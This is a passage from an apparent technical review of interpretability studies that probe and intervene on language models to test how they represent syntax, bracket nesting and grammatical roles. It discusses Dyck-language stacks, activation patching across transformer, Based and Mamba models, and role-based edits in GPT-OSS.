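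The models with restricted attention come closest to a causal test, and they count somewhat against the idea that models rely on attention between phrase ends. In one, attention depended only on the distance between two symbols. In the other, each head averaged over a fixed window of earlier symbols, so neither model could pick out phrase ends by their content. Yet both learned the hardest grammar better than the original GPT-2 design did, and probes recovered phrase types from them about as well as from the best models. Phrases can therefore become decodable without attention between phrase ends. Such attention may still explain why the model with relative positions had less than half the divergence of the distance-only model. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, and the fixed-window model had wider hidden states, so small differences may not mean much.

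*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer that parses using an attention pattern much like the one Allen-Zhu and Li observed. This proves that such a parser is possible, but not that training produces one. The direct test would replace the hidden state at the end of one phrase with the state from the end of a different type of phrase, and check whether the continuation changes as the grammar requires. No published work seems to have done this with a grammar of comparable difficulty.

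### Brackets, depth and the top of the stack

Most interventions in this area use simpler languages made of brackets. In a Dyck language, brackets must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. A parser can put each opening bracket on a stack and remove it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top of the stack then determines which closing bracket may come next.

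*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a solution that people designed for matching brackets with a two-layer transformer. The first layer attends equally to all brackets so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing one as −1. After "([{}", the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, which equals the depth, 2, divided by the position, 4. The second layer then attends to the latest opening bracket with the same depth. The depths in "([{}" are 1, 2, 3 and 2, so this is "[", and if the next bracket is a closing one, it has to be "]".

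Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were 98.2% to 100% accurate on brackets that closed at least ten positions after they opened. Probes recovered depth and tree distance from the hidden states. In the 64-dimensional models, the second layer's head put at least 98% of its attention on the top of the stack, compared with about 1% if attention were spread evenly.

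They then tested harder versions with more bracket types or deeper nesting. Blocking attention to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Deleting the depth directions had no effect, although the probe's depth estimates correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Deleting a few distance directions had almost no effect, but deleting the same number of random directions substantially hurt performance.

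Activation patching was consistent with the attention result. Restoring the closing bracket's hidden state from an intact run recovered none of the lost accuracy when done before the second layer's attention, and all of it when done afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses top-of-stack attention, while the depth and distance directions are only decodable. The second conclusion needs care because their probes read the output of the second layer, after the head has already retrieved its bracket. If they deleted the directions at the same point, the test came too late to show whether the head needs depth to find the bracket. Their further edits, to the vectors from which the head computes its attention, suggest that it does. Similarly, in BERT, erasing grammatical number at the noun stops having an effect once the information has moved elsewhere.

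The 96.7 points are also less surprising because these models have only two heads. An MLP cannot move information between positions, so the models had hardly any other way to carry the type of the opening bracket from one position to another. In a larger model, other heads might make up for the loss.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) found the opposite result for depth. The study used Shuffle languages, in which each type of bracket has to balance but the types may cross, so "([)]" is valid. An earlier study, *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025), had found that probes could decode the depth of each bracket type. Singh trained a one-layer model to list every symbol that could come next, then removed the main direction of a depth probe from its final hidden states. The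 share of strings the model handled without a mistake fell from 100% to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

The edit changed the output, but this is only weak evidence about how the model computes depth. In these languages, a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so the final hidden state has to encode something very close to depth to predict which brackets can close. The edit was made to that state, with only the output step after it. The measure is also harsh because it counts a string as correct only if every position is right. If a model got 90% of positions right and its errors were independent, only about 6% of strings with 26 symbols would be free of mistakes. Accuracy per position fell much less than accuracy on whole strings.

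The two results are compatible. The directions that encode depth mattered when the answer was a depth, but not when it was a bracket type that attention had already retrieved.

### Solutions without a visible stack

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, show that a model can solve a bracket language without any attention pattern that looks like a stack. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer encodes only the type and depth of each bracket. If such a model predicts perfectly at every length, then, under mild conditions, each matched pair of brackets has to cancel out in the second layer:

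$$u(t, o) + u(t, c) = 0$$

Here $t$ is the latest bracket, $o$ and $c$ are a matched pair, and $u$ is what each adds to the attention output at $t$. A closed pair should leave no trace in this output because it doesn't affect what may come next. Otherwise, enough closed pairs would outweigh the bracket that does.

A model can cancel matched brackets without attending to the top of the stack. Suppose it has read "([]" and attends equally to all three brackets. If "(" adds a vector $p$, "[" adds $q$ and "]" adds $-q$, the sum is $p$, which identifies "(" as the open bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can generate Dyck strings of any length, and the ones they trained were more than 99% accurate.

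Wen and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way on strings of two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on a test string was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

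Accuracy dropped on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, with larger drops in models that violated the balance condition more. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for changing predictions after an irrelevant block of closed brackets, the violations shrank and accuracy on long strings rose. This result is better evidence for the balance condition than the correlation between violations and accuracy drops, because they changed the property themselves.

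Sharma and colleagues' models did attend to the top of the stack, possibly because their language was larger. The cancelling solution needs a distinguishable vector for every combination of type and depth. Wen and colleagues' models had 50 dimensions for 8 combinations, while Sharma and colleagues' models had at most 64 dimensions for the 200 combinations in their basic language. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly by varying the size of the language.

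Interventions can distinguish the two solutions when the attention pattern alone might mislead. In a model that cancels pairs, blocking attention to a closed bracket should also lower performance, because its partner would be left uncancelled. In Sharma and colleagues' models, blocking a random link lowered performance by only 1.4 points, so the models were probably retrieving one bracket instead of adding up all of them.

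### Retrieving a symbol's relative in a tree

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, which gives each rule a probability. Every rule ends in a terminal, which counts as the parent of the other symbols the rule creates. In the task, called associative treecall, the model reads a string, is given one member of a parent-child pair (the key), and has to produce the other (the value). The two symbols can be any distance apart, so the model cannot rely on a fixed offset.

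To trace the link, they corrupted the key in the string, which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in the input to the second layer. If restoring it at the value brings the answer back, the first layer must have copied the key's identity there. If restoring it at the final query brings the answer back, the first layer must have retrieved the answer in one step.

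They developed the test on a simpler task without a grammar, in which each value comes right after its key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the right answer is "3". These are the probabilities of the right answer for their widest models. Based and Mamba are alternatives to the standard transformer that process long texts with fewer computing resources.

| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
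| Intact | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.3% |
| Key corrupted | 4.8% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Restored at the key | 5.3% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Restored at the value | 100.0% | 98.5% | 5.4% |
| Restored at the query | 4.3% | 7.1% | 90.3% |

The pattern largely held on the tree task, but architectures varied more. Transformers and Based mostly stored the link at the value, while Mamba, the most accurate model, retrieved it directly. When Arora and colleagues trained Mamba without the component that mixes neighbouring symbols, it still learned the task but stored the link at the value, as transformers do. Models trained on the same grammar can therefore reach similar accuracy through different mechanisms.

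The models still scored well above zero on the tree task with the key corrupted, because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others and the models had learned which. So an artificial grammar does not remove statistical shortcuts by itself. The designer has to either make the pairs equally likely or measure how well a model does without the key, as this test did.

The interventions also don't show how the model works out a symbol's parent, which is the step that matters most for syntax. Corrupting the key changes the symbol at one position in the tree but not the tree's shape, so restoring it shows only where that symbol's identity travels. The agreement circuit found in Pythia-1b also leaves this step unexplained.

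### From letter lists to GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues applied one kind of edit both to small networks trained on artificial tasks and to GPT-OSS-20b. They approximate a hidden state as

$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for an item, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ map the sum into the model's own space. In the simplest case, A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list "C A" is then (3, 1). To turn it into "C B", the experimenter subtracts (0, 1) for A in second place and adds (0, 2) for B in second place, which gives (3, 2).

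The small networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. McCoy and colleagues replaced the networks' encodings with approximations in which each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. In every combination of network and task, the output was still right at least 97% of the time on average. Edits to single letters worked almost perfectly. Approximations that gave all letters the same role failed, as they should when order matters, but succeeded in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. This control makes it unlikely that the method would find any structure the experimenter proposed.

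In GPT-OSS, 31 types of edit on arithmetic, logic, short programs and sentences succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, with 100 examples of each type.

A further test separated sentence structure from word order. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place. The same is true in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", but there "popular" moves from the object into a phrase that modifies the object. If the edits only changed word positions, each should work on the other's sentence. These are the success rates when the task was to change the tense, with one figure for each of the two sentence types:

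| Modifier in the sentence, direction of the move | Edit made for this structure | Edit made for the other structure |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Prepositional phrase, earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
| Relative clause, later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| Relative clause, earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

The edits clearly depend on structure for prepositional phrases, but the wrong edit often worked too for relative clauses. The encoding of relative clauses therefore seems to mix structure with word order.

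The approximation also worked for most nouns in roles they never had in its training data, so it is not just a list of memorised noun-role pairs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) built activation patches from the same kind of item-and-role vectors in another pretrained model, OLMo-2-13B. These patches restored the model's behaviour almost exactly as much as ordinary patches did across layers and 14 word positions.

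GPT-OSS's output on these tasks clearly depends on grammatical roles, but the results are much weaker evidence about parsing. McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles and did not study how GPT-OSS assigns them. A successful approximation also shows only that the proposed roles contain enough information for the approximation, and they may contain more than the model encodes.

Results from the hidden states of full stops suggest the opposite. In seven language models, these states contain much of the preceding sentence, but roles based on word order approximated them better than syntactic roles did. This held even when McCoy and colleagues trained a network to produce a parse tree from the states. The models do not seem to store whatever syntax they build in the hidden state of the full stop.

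The sentences were also easier than ordinary text. They came from a context-free grammar with a small set of constructions, and in the tense task, a noun inside a prepositional phrase always matched the noun before it in number. McCoy and colleagues added this rule so that each sentence would have only one right answer, but the rule also excludes attractors such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet".
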